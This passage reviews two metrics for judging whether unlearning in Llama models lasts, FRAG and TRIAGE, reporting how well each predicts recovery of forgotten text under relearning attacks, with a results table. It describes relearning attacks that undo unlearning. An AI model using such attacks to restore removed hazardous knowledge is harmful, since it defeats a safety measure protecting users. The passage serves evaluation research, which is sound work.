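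Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on 30 unlearned Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters, using an attack that combined forgotten and retained examples. FRAG had a rank correlation of $-0.78$ with the amount of forgotten text that returned, where $-1$ would be a perfect prediction, compared with $-0.36$ for distance. FRAG's correlation was still $-0.74$ without the models made with the researchers' own pruning method, which follows the same principle.

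Much of that success seems to come from separating pruning methods, which change a few weights a lot, from methods that change nearly all the weights a little. Within the second group, FRAG is poor at predicting how much of the unlearned material returns after retraining. These are the average results for the model with 1 billion parameters. A higher FRAG should mean that less returns.

| Method | FRAG | Rise in the score for forgotten text |
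|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.000 | 0.205 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.002 | 0.315 |
| GradDiff | 0.003 | 0.318 |
| RMU | 0.004 | 0.637 |

The ranking is exactly backwards. The differences in FRAG are tiny, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it distinguishes such methods only coarsely, but they are the methods most developers use. FRAG also combines weights from many layers, so rewriting the model in an equivalent form could change the score without changing any output.

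*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures how much unlearning changes the model's sensitivity to its weights. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the loss over a body of text, before and after unlearning. It does this for the forgotten text, related text that the model should keep, and general text.

Across 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, those that had changed more on the forgotten text tended to recover more under a relearning attack, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of this is expected, because three methods had barely changed the model and so left it almost nothing to relearn. Three other methods had changed the model a lot on both the forgotten text and general text, and those models recovered little because they had largely stopped working.

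Five methods, including RMU, NPO and DPO, fell between these extremes: they changed the model on the forgotten text but not much on general text. The attack raised their accuracy by 6 to 30 points. Ataee and Triantafillou state that a large change does not certify durable removal. A developer could use the measurement to spot models that look resistant only because they are broken, but would still have to test the rest by attacking them.
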